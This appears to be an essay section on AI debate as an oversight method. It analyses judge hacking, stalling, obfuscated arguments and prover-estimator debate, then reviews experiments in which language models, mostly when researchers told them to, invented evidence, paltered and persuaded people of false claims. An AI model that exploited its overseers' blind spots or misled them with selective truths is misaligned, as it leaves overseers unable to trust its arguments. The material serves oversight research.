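Some debates would reach the wrong answer even if the judge never reasoned badly. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debate as a mathematical game to work out when the most persuasive answer is also the most accurate. Both AIs know the true state of the world. Each picks an answer, they take turns arguing, and the judge can check one fact before dividing the reward between them. The debate's error is the distance between the winning answer and the truth. A debate is truth-promoting if this error is always zero when both AIs play as well as possible, and ε-truth-promoting if it is never more than ε.

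They study a simple version called feature debate, which resembles the experiment with handwritten digits. The world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the true answer f is some function of them. An argument consists of revealing one feature. The model leaves out false claims about features, because the opponent could point out such a lie and the judge could check it. The judge knows in advance how likely every possible world is and updates perfectly on what the AIs reveal, but has the patience for only a limited number of features. If the AIs answer a₁ and a₂, and the judge ends up with the estimate f̂, the first AI's reward is

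u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second AI's reward is the negative of this. Each AI gains by being closer than its opponent to what the judge ends up believing. The truth, f, doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose the question is whether all of a drug's 100 trials were sound, and each AI answers with a number from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). The judge starts out 99% confident in each trial, independently of the others, and each AI may reveal one. If one trial was flawed, either AI can reveal it, and the judge correctly concludes that the answer is no. If all 100 were sound, the AIs can show the judge at most two of them. Any of the other 98 could still be flawed, so the judge puts the chance that all were sound at 0.99^98, or about 37%. An AI that answers 0.37 then beats one that gives the true answer, 1. In this setting, debate is good at exposing a flaw but bad at showing that there are none.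 A developer asking whether a model is safe may prefer errors in that direction, but they could also make debate too cautious to be useful.

An AI can also gain by wasting turns. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of the 100 trials favored the drug, and each trial was equally likely to go either way. The judge stays at 50% until the AIs have revealed every trial. If each AI has 50 turns, together they have just enough to reveal all 100. But an AI that expects to lose can use a turn to describe the color of the tablets, which leaves the judge at 50% and turns a loss into a draw. Kovařík and Carey argue that incentives to stall or to confuse the judge would carry over from their simple model to practical debates. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, which might catch some of these failures. If the opinion is still swinging between the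 two sides at the end, the debate isn't working.

### Judge hacking

Human judges also make errors that Kovařík and Carey's judge does not. Some of these errors are systematic, meaning that people make them in the same direction each time, so a debater can predict and target them. Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting errors in the judge's reasoning instead of by being right.

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) examines this problem. It shows that systematic errors by judges could allow dishonest debaters to win, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In a recursive debate, such as the prime-counting debate, the AIs break a claim into parts, choose one to dispute, break that into smaller parts, and continue until they reach something the judge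 can decide directly. The judge rules only on the last part, and the debaters' choices determine which part that is.

Suppose Alice wants to show that a new painkiller is safer than Tylenol. She could build her case so that any challenge eventually comes down to whether a certain coating agent is hard on the liver. If most people, including the judge, wrongly believe that it is, she wins that point and her whole case stands. She can do this without changing the judge's mind about anything, by finding a false belief the judge already holds and making the outcome depend on it.

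A judge's accuracy on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of how well they would do in a debate. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes the questions that people normally receive from those that trained debaters would bring to them. Suppose judges are wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions. If the debaters steer 80% of their disputes into that 1%, the judges will decide about 80% of disputes wrongly. Developers can at least see which questions the debaters end up asking, and could look for strange clusters among them. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata also consider it crucial to study the worst claims a debater could reach, not just average ones.

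Irving proposes a partial remedy, in which Alice argues for a claim and Bob may overrule the judge on a small fraction of questions, such as 1%. Alice can then win only with an argument that holds up whichever 1% of the judge's answers Bob rewrites. To stop Bob from overruling the judge whenever it suits him, the developers save a copy of him before the debate. They ask this copy which answers it would reject, and test it on random questions to make sure it rejects no more than 1%.

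Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how to find the right value of ε when many important questions have no known answers to check the judges against. Dai also pointed out that a single dispute may involve only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could overrule the judge on every one that mattered. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could give more accurate answers, which would give some idea of the judges' error rate. Irving also suggested that developers could raise ε until debate stopped making progress on useful work and then lower it a little, but admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It would base the safety margin on how high ε can go before that progress stops, rather than on how often judges are wrong.

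### What a jury can correct

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that juries could reduce judge hacking. The idea works well when judges err independently. Suppose each is wrong 20% of the time. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two are wrong or all three are, which has a probability of

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or 10.4%. For a majority of seven, the figure is 3.3%.

This changes if some questions mislead most people. Each row of the table is a type of question, and the jurors are drawn at random from the population.

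| Share of people who get the question wrong | One judge errs | Majority of three errs | Majority of seven errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A majority vote amplifies whatever most people think. If 60% of people are wrong about a question, a jury is more likely to be wrong than a single judge. If everyone has the same blind spot, a debater who exploits it wins however large the jury is. An average error rate can hide this. Judges might be wrong 20% of the time because each makes random mistakes, or because everyone is wrong about the same fifth of questions. A single judge would have the same error rate in both cases, but a jury would help only in the first.

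Diverse juries should do better, because a claim that fools laypeople may not fool pharmacists, and there should be fewer claims that fool enough of both. But the debater may know who is on the jury. Suppose seven known jurors have independent blind spots, each covering 20% of questions. A majority of them will be wrong about 3.3% of questions. A debater who can predict their answers and has 100 unrelated claims to choose from has about a 97% chance of finding at least one that fools a majority. The same selection effect makes tailored explanations dangerous. Picking the jurors at random after the debate would prevent the debater from targeting their particular blind spots, but it could still look for errors that most people share.

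Carro and colleagues list other questions that Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave open, such as whether jurors should discuss the case, how much weight to give jurors' confidence, and whether to mix people with AIs. When Carro and colleagues tested panels of identical AI judges, majority voting did not correct an error the judges shared, and adding more judges did not help.

### Obfuscated arguments

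An opponent can expose only the flaws it can find. Beth Barnes's *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), which followed experiments with debate at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, explains that both debaters may be certain an obfuscated argument contains a flaw and still be unable to find it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains this with prime numbers. Computers can quickly test whether a number hundreds of digits long is prime, but there is no known fast way to find the factors of one that isn't. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She says that no number from 2 up to its square root divides it, splits that range into ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the quick test, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false,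 but neither he nor Alice knows which. If he picks an interval at random, Alice splits it into ten, and they keep repeating this, the chance that his interval still contains a factor after six rounds is one in a million. When they reach a single number, the judge will almost certainly find that it isn't a factor, and Alice will win.

Similar arguments can arise outside arithmetic. An AI could write a program as one huge, tangled function, which an experienced reviewer would expect to be full of bugs without being able to point to one. It could also support a new drug with a thousand calculations, any of which might contain the error that produced an implausible result. The judge then has no good rule for deciding who wins. Ruling for Alice whenever Bob fails to find a flaw rewards obfuscation, but ruling against her whenever her argument is too long to check punishes honest AIs with long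 but correct arguments.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step in a form that people can judge, but this may be impossible in practice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may have learned shortcuts during training that answer a question in a few steps, while a version people could follow might be far too long for the AI to write. The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can really answer the kind of question her argument depends on. For example, Bob could multiply two large primes and ask her which interval contains the smaller one. He would know the answer, and if she didn't, the judge would have reason to doubt her other claims about intervals. The test only works if Bob can invent similar questions whose answers he knows, which he can't always do.

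### Prover-estimator debate

In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, Alice, the prover, makes the argument. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of it is to be true, and doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few smaller claims.
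3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. The rules use Bob's new probabilities to draw an outcome, true or false, for the larger claim, and score what Alice said in step 2 against it.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process on it from step 2.
6. When a claim is simple enough, Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, the judge decides the claim, and the rules score her against the judge's answer.

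Alice's score in each round is, apart from a weight,

direction × (outcome − Bob's probability)

where the direction is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise, and the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. Bob's score is the negative of hers.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, exactly one of them is false, and neither AI knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. He can still say that the argument as a whole fails, because he knows one part is false. Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten she is right and gains 0.1, and one time in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" gives the same average. She could gain on average only if she knew where the flaw was. An honest Alice, who knows all ten parts are true, gains 0.1 every time she says "too low", and more if Bob's probabilities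 are lower.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with computation comparable to hers. However, their bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts into which Alice divides a claim at each step. This factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is useful only when q is small.

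For an honest Alice to win, her argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's probabilities can't overturn the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. Suppose 200 of 300 studies favor a drug. The majority disappears if 50 of those 200 turn out to be wrong, so a 25% error rate can overturn the conclusion with certainty, which gives ρ = 4. In a proof with 100 essential steps, an error rate of 1% per step can do the same, so ρ = 100.

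If the AIs break claims down d times, they need on the order of ρ^d training debates to learn anything useful. With five rounds, that is about a thousand debates when ρ is 4 and ten billion when ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having AIs prove mathematical claims in a form that a computer can check, and saving this kind of debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Their original definition of stability contained an error that affected the main theorem. Three new co-authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

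If Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct. This makes the protocol safer, but it also means rejecting some true answers. Barnes commented that the original problem was to distinguish honest unstable arguments from obfuscated ones, which the protocol doesn't do. Brown-Cohen and Irving note in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. The judge then needs some reason to think the evidence is independent. Fifty trials that all used the same faulty blood test would look like strong evidence but could all be wrong.

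AIs also might not learn to play the game as the theory assumes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, as prover and estimator on questions about long passages of text, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The AIs learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing, and they didn't become more truthful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the game rewards and what models can learn from this kind of training, and say that the small scale was not the only cause. But a model with about a billion parameters may be too weak to divide an argument sensibly or estimate probabilities well, so the result is weak evidence about what stronger models would do.

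Prover-estimator debate would not remove systematic human error even if the AIs played perfectly, because the judge still decides the last claim. Suppose that claim is that a coating agent makes Tylenol hard on the liver. Bob correctly gives it a probability of 5%, Alice says this is too low, and the judge, who shares the common belief, rules that the claim is true. Alice gains 0.95 and Bob loses as much. Bob would have done better to say 95%, so training teaches him to predict the judge's mistake.

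If people's answers depend on the wording, predicting the judge may not protect Bob either. Suppose judges accept that 95% of patients suffer no liver damage but reject the claim that 5% do suffer it. Bob can either match them on both claims, which makes his probabilities contradict each other, or stay consistent and disagree with them on one. Alice chooses the wording, so she can exploit either the contradiction or the disagreement.

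Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems that still need solving. In the discussion of the protocol, Irving described debate as a faster way to get the result of a huge computation that consults people at every step. If people are biased, the full computation may give the wrong answer, and even a perfect debate would reproduce it. Irving is particularly concerned about organizations that plan to use such methods to supervise automated safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". The judge would then already want to believe an AI that argued for a flawed scheme.

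## Whether false explanations persuade as well as true ones

When listeners don't already want to believe a false argument, its success depends on the truth advantage, which is how much more persuasive true claims are than false ones. If the advantage is large, persuasive AI is less worrying in general, and the objection to debate is weaker. Raters would tend to approve of true explanations without having to check them, so training on their approval would mostly reward the truth. A judge would tend to side with the honest debater even if its rebuttals were mediocre. If there is no advantage, both concerns remain serious.

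To measure the advantage fairly, researchers would have the same speaker argue equally hard for true and false claims, to listeners equally open to both. Denecke and Gabarron's survey of medical advice did not do this, but other experiments come closer.

### Explanations of news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI told the participant whether the headline was true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. About half of these verdicts were wrong. Roughly half of the participants saw only the verdict, while the others also saw an explanation. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations by completing phrases such as "This is false because".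 The researchers call an explanation deceptive if it supports the wrong verdict. The honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity.

An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), lists some of the explanations. One true headline reported that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland. According to the deceptive explanation, he had never visited troops in Poland, only troops in Germany who might later go there. The honest explanation was that he had been in Poland in March. The deceptive explanation is the better argument because, if it were true, the headline would have to be false, whereas the honest one leaves open whether he visited any troops while he was there.

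The average ratings after the AI's feedback, calculated from the study's regression results, were as follows.

| What the AI provided | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict only | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct verdict and honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict only | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict and deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The wrong verdict alone caused most of the shift in participants' ratings. Adding a deceptive explanation moved ratings by about another quarter of a point, which was enough for participants to find false headlines more believable than true ones. Honest explanations added less to the effect of correct verdicts.

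Danry and colleagues also compared how far each kind of explanation moved people from their first rating. For false headlines, the average change was 0.39 points with an honest explanation and 0.68 with a deceptive one. For true headlines, it was 0.54 and 0.94. An appendix table labels the second pair as results for trivia questions, but judging by the number of ratings, they are probably for headlines, as the main text says. The researchers conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones.

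That conclusion is probably too strong. The researchers did not preregister this comparison (commit to it before collecting the data). The difference also partly reflects how far ratings could move in each direction. The figures imply that participants first rated false headlines at about 2, so an honest explanation could lower the rating by only one point, while a deceptive one could raise it by three. True headlines started a little above 3, so the possible movement was more equal, and deceptive explanations still moved ratings further. The study is good evidence that false explanations can persuade about as well as true ones, and weaker evidence that they persuade better.

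A smaller experiment by the same group supports the same conclusion. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing as honest AI systems* (2022), 128 participants judged 14 headlines. Averaged over true and false headlines, honest explanations raised participants' accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and deceptive ones lowered it by about the same amount.

Participants in the larger study did notice some bad reasoning. An explanation is logically valid if the AI's verdict would follow from it if it were true. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood had announced an event, and the invalid explanation supporting it described a bus tour instead. Participants rated false headlines 0.35 points lower after an invalid deceptive explanation than after a valid one. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. Danry and colleagues suggest teaching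 people to spot logical errors, which would help against explanations that contain them. But the explanation about troops in Germany contains no logical error, and nobody can tell from logic alone where Biden went. More capable models would presumably write fewer invalid explanations.

Other traits we might expect to protect people made little difference. Participants who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were no less affected. Those who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated their knowledge. Nobody tested what the participants knew, so this doesn't show that real experts would be easy to mislead.

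The effect also depended on the subject. When Danry and colleagues repeated the experiment with trivia questions, adding a deceptive explanation to a wrong verdict did not make it more persuasive. They suggest that people have little at stake in trivia and will accept an answer without reasons.

### Arguments for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues came closer to a fair test in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100 took part, so their ratings had about as much room to rise as to fall. The researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. The participant and the AI chatted for about five minutes, or about ten in the fourth experiment, and the participant then rated the theory again. In the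 first three experiments, a fact-checking AI classified 91% of the theories as false.

| AI model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to argue only with the truth | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
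| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Except in the third row, the prompts allowed the models to invent evidence on either side. The differences between the two directions in the first two rows could be due to chance. The confidence intervals are consistent with a truth advantage of at most about one point with the unrestricted GPT-4o and 3.6 points with the standard version. Among the newer models, Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive when arguing against the theories, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 were more persuasive when arguing for them.

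Individual beliefs could change a lot. One participant was 49% sure that the government controls people's behavior with chemtrails (chemical trails supposedly left by aircraft). This rose to 99% after standard GPT-4o supported the theory with made-up evidence.

Very large changes in belief were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Large changes were also more often towards the truth in the fourth experiment. False arguments mostly convinced people that a theory was plausible, while true ones led a minority to largely stop believing it. This difference helps a supervisor less when she is already close to a decision. If she needs to be 60% confident to approve a plan and starts at 55%, a false argument only has to raise her confidence by 5 points to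 get it approved.

Participants in the first two experiments also preferred the AI that misled them. In the first, they rated the strength of its arguments at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the AI that argued against the theory. They found it more informative and more collaborative, and no more biased. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 after the other conversations. They may have preferred the misleading AI because they half believed the theories, which the other AI contradicted. This preference is less certain than the changes in belief, because in the paper's combined analysis of all four experiments, the ratings favored the AI that argued against the theories.

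People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for the theory, the share who would post in support rose by only about nine points, a change that may have been due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry that sharing something false will damage their reputation. A reviewer who had to defend her approval of an AI model in public might be more careful for the same reason, though the experiment did not test this.

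### Corrections and instructions to be accurate

After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information. A second AI then rebutted the false claims in the conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails ended at 10%.

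In the fourth experiment, the second AI also corrected false claims that the first had made while arguing against a theory. Those corrections did not undo the persuasion. So the truth does seem to have an advantage once someone has exposed the false evidence, which is encouraging for debate. But the conditions were unusually favorable, because the correction came within minutes and the researchers had told participants whom to distrust. In a debate, the judge hears each AI accuse the other, and no neutral party says which accusation is right.

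The third experiment tested a simple safeguard, a prompt telling standard GPT-4o that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments for conspiracy theories then raised belief by 4.6 points, less than half as much as before, while its arguments against them remained about as effective. The drop was partly because GPT-4o did not argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. In many of those, it began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the other 85%, it still raised belief about two-thirds as much as before.

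GPT-4o could do this by paltering, or misleading people with true statements. With the instruction, clearly false claims fell from 23% to 6% of its supporting claims, but it could still pick suggestive facts and leave out the context that made them harmless. Lies seem to have contributed little to persuasion even without the instruction. In the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points, compared with 11.9 across all of them. An opponent in a debate would therefore have to show the judge what the true statements left out, as well as look for false ones.

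When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in most of the others and refused in the rest, and participants' belief fell by 14 points on average. The other three models in the fourth experiment tried to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations. About 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims in support of the theories were false, compared with 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. Of these three, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most and Gemini 3 Pro the least, so a higher share of false claims did not obviously make a model more persuasive, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

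### Models that argue for what they believe

Truth could also have an advantage if AIs argued less well for claims they thought were false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue with a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the same questions several times and in different words. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated one another, arguing for both sides.

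All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the answer they had given before, both in debate and in consultancy, where they had no opponent. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea behind debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

However, the judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and no people judged the debates. It chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever argued for it, so it seems to have relied heavily on its own opinion. That opinion may often have matched the debaters'. For example, one question was whether a judge in a criminal case should take a bribe, and most models would presumably say no. A model arguing against bribery would then be defending both its own view and the judge's, so we can't tell which helped it win. Factors unrelated to the arguments also influenced the judge. When the debaters took turns, it favored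 the second speaker in nearly every pairing.

Ratings of the arguments' quality showed the opposite pattern. The researchers showed another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the debater's own view and one against it. GPT-5-chat found the arguments against the debater's own view clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to offer more evidence and to attack the opponent more. Carro and colleagues suggest an explanation from psychology, though they are unsure whether it applies to AI. Lying takes people more mental effort and often leads them to tell longer, more elaborate stories, and readers may mistake this elaboration for quality.

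A simpler explanation is that the debaters were defending the less popular side, so they had more objections to answer and needed more evidence. They could write better arguments and still lose if the judge disagreed with them. Under either explanation, supervisors who reward clarity and detail could favor arguments the AI doesn't believe.

Even if the advantage is real, it comes from arguing for what the AI believes, whether or not the belief is true. An AI that was sincerely mistaken about a drug would have the same advantage when it defended the mistake. The models also did not always use the advantage. When the researchers described a judge who would disagree with a model's view, the model often chose to argue for the judge's side instead.

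### Conversational style and checking

Approval also depends on how an AI talks. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant sent it a ready-made question and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a news story from Sundar's university, Penn State. Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to people being less likely to see a chatty AI as a mere machine that cannot make subjective judgments.

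All the information was false, so the experiment doesn't measure whether true information persuades better than false information. A friendly style probably makes true answers more credible too, but it still makes a rater's approval weaker evidence that an answer is true, because the rater may be responding to the tone.

The researchers also tested ways to prompt people to check the answer. Some participants saw only an icon warning that the information might be wrong, and this did not reduce their trust. Others had a button for checking the answer, and clicking it was either required or optional. Trust fell only among those who clicked it. McVerry reports that nearly half of the participants checked the answer when they had the chance.

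The people who chose to check may have been more skeptical from the start, so the button may have helped less than this suggests. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, similarly found that some users always check a chatbot's answers and others never do. People continued to rely on chatbots even when they had fact-checking tools, and a warm tone made them agree more often with wrong answers. An organization that relies on a reviewer would therefore do better to require checks than to offer them. But a check only helps if there is something reliable to check against, which there is for the claim that ginger cures cancer but not for a new analysis of trial records.

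### Whether the advantage comes from the listener or the speaker

The experiments give little reason to hope that listeners will recognize the truth when they hear it. In the studies by Danry et al. and Costello et al., false arguments changed people's beliefs about as much as true ones. The very large changes of mind and the social media posts are evidence for a truth advantage, but many decisions don't require a large change of mind or a public statement. The topics may also matter, since few people can check a news headline or a claim about the September 11 attacks from their own knowledge. People might do much better on subjects they know well.

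True explanations had the clearest advantage when models avoided misleading people. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote false theories, and GPT-4o became much worse at promoting them when told to be accurate. These results are encouraging for companies that want to prevent misuse of their models, but the advantage depends on how developers train and instruct a model. True explanations had no such advantage with the other leading models that Costello and colleagues tested, even though those models had their developers' standard safeguards. Training that rewards whatever people approve of could remove the advantage.

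Researchers asked for almost all of the false arguments in these experiments, so the results don't show how often an AI would mislead people without being told to. But most listeners won't reject an AI's false argument just because it is false, according to the same results. Telling an AI to be accurate may help less with new research results than with well-known conspiracy theories, because the AI may be unable to identify which results are wrong.

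So an honest AI in a debate can't count on sounding more convincing than a dishonest one. It has to win by showing the judge what is wrong with the other side's case. The corrections in the experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that people respond well to having false claims rebutted, at least when they know whom to trust.

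## Whether tailoring to the individual makes persuasion stronger

Danry and colleagues did not tailor their false explanations to individual participants, but the explanations still changed minds. An AI that knew something about each reader might be more persuasive, because it could choose an explanation that reader would accept. The size of any advantage matters for supervision, because an AI searching for such an explanation needs a model of that reader to guide the search. Most experiments have found that tailoring adds little, but they have mostly tested the kind of tailoring that matters least to a supervisor.

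### Three kinds of tailoring

Suppose an AI is trying to convince the patient in the Tylenol example of its story about the coating agent. With demographic tailoring, it has the information that she is a 62-year-old retired teacher, and it writes what it predicts will convince such people. With psychological tailoring, it has a personality profile showing that she tends to be anxious, so it stresses safety. With conversational tailoring, it may start with no information and learn from what she says. If she mentions that she once read a leaflet about liver damage but can't remember which drug it covered, the AI learns what worries her and what she can't check.

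The theoretical worry is mostly about conversational tailoring, in which an AI adapts to what a person says. Being a retired teacher is weak evidence of whether someone will notice a missing step in an argument, but her questions may reveal exactly where she is lost. A model rewarded for approval may even learn during training which users it can manipulate. But conversational tailoring is hard to isolate in an experiment. Researchers can easily give a chatbot demographic facts or withhold them, but they can't stop it from responding to what people say without removing the conversation itself.

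Studies of single written messages have had mixed results on the other two kinds. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that GPT-4's political messages were persuasive, but tailoring them to the reader's personal attributes did not make them more so, regardless of which attributes were used or how many. This may be because the same argument for a policy works best for nearly everyone, or because GPT-4 was wrong about what people in narrow demographic groups believe.

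Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found an advantage when ChatGPT matched messages to readers' psychological profiles. They ran seven small studies with a total of 1,788 participants. Teeny and Matz also warned against reading too much into Hackenburg and Margetts's null result for political messages. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, and said their result might be a lower bound on what language models can do with personal data.

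### GPT-4 with and without personal data

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on tailoring in live debate, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to use this information to choose arguments that would persuade that person.

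Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side afterward, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
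| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat the human baseline. Excluding ties, it was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time. GPT-4 without the data may also have been better than humans, so measuring the effect of personal data requires comparing the two versions directly. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) traced that figure to a calculation error. In the corrected analysis, personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07).

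The corrected result is consistent with personal data giving no benefit or doubling the odds. Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, too few to tell whether personal data helped. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between the two versions. They suspect that any benefit came from which issues GPT-4 raised.

The format may have favored tailoring. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. Using personal data to choose them may matter less when an AI has room for 25 claims. The debates also differed from ordinary conversation because people often had to defend views they didn't hold, under time pressure, against an anonymous opponent. The personal data had no clear effect on the topics people felt most strongly about.

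### Personalization and other ways to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which can measure small effects. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the conversations. They put the participant's initial opinion and stated reasons in the prompt, trained models on conversations labeled with such information, or used it to select the model's replies. Some methods also used demographic and political details.

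| What the researchers changed | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalization, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| A program that selects the most persuasive reply, with open models | 2.32 |
| The same program with commercial models | 0.63 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.50 |
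| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |

Without personalization, a conversation moved people by about 8.5 points. Personalization made AI about 5% more persuasive, and no method of personalizing added more than one point. The effect of model size is less certain for commercial models, because their developers train them in different ways after the initial training. The two versions of GPT-4o show how much that later training can matter.

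Tailoring can help only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose half of voters move 10 points after hearing argument A and 8 after argument B, and the other half do the reverse. An AI that gives everyone the same argument moves them by 9 points on average. An AI that always picks the better argument for each person moves them by 10, and one that picks it three times in four moves them by 9.5. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small effect of tailoring they found as evidence that people don't differ much in which political arguments move them.

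The 0.43 points are what an AI gains from having information about someone before the conversation. They don't include any gain from adapting to what the person says during it, because the models without personal data could do that too.

Conversations may have persuaded people better than single messages in this study partly by answering their particular doubts, but a conversation also has room for many more claims. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports on other research in which neither customized messages nor conversations worked better than a single basic argument. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo answered 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories with evidence fitted to each person, and their belief fell by about 20%. This shows that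 tailored evidence can work well, but not how much of the effect was due to the tailoring.

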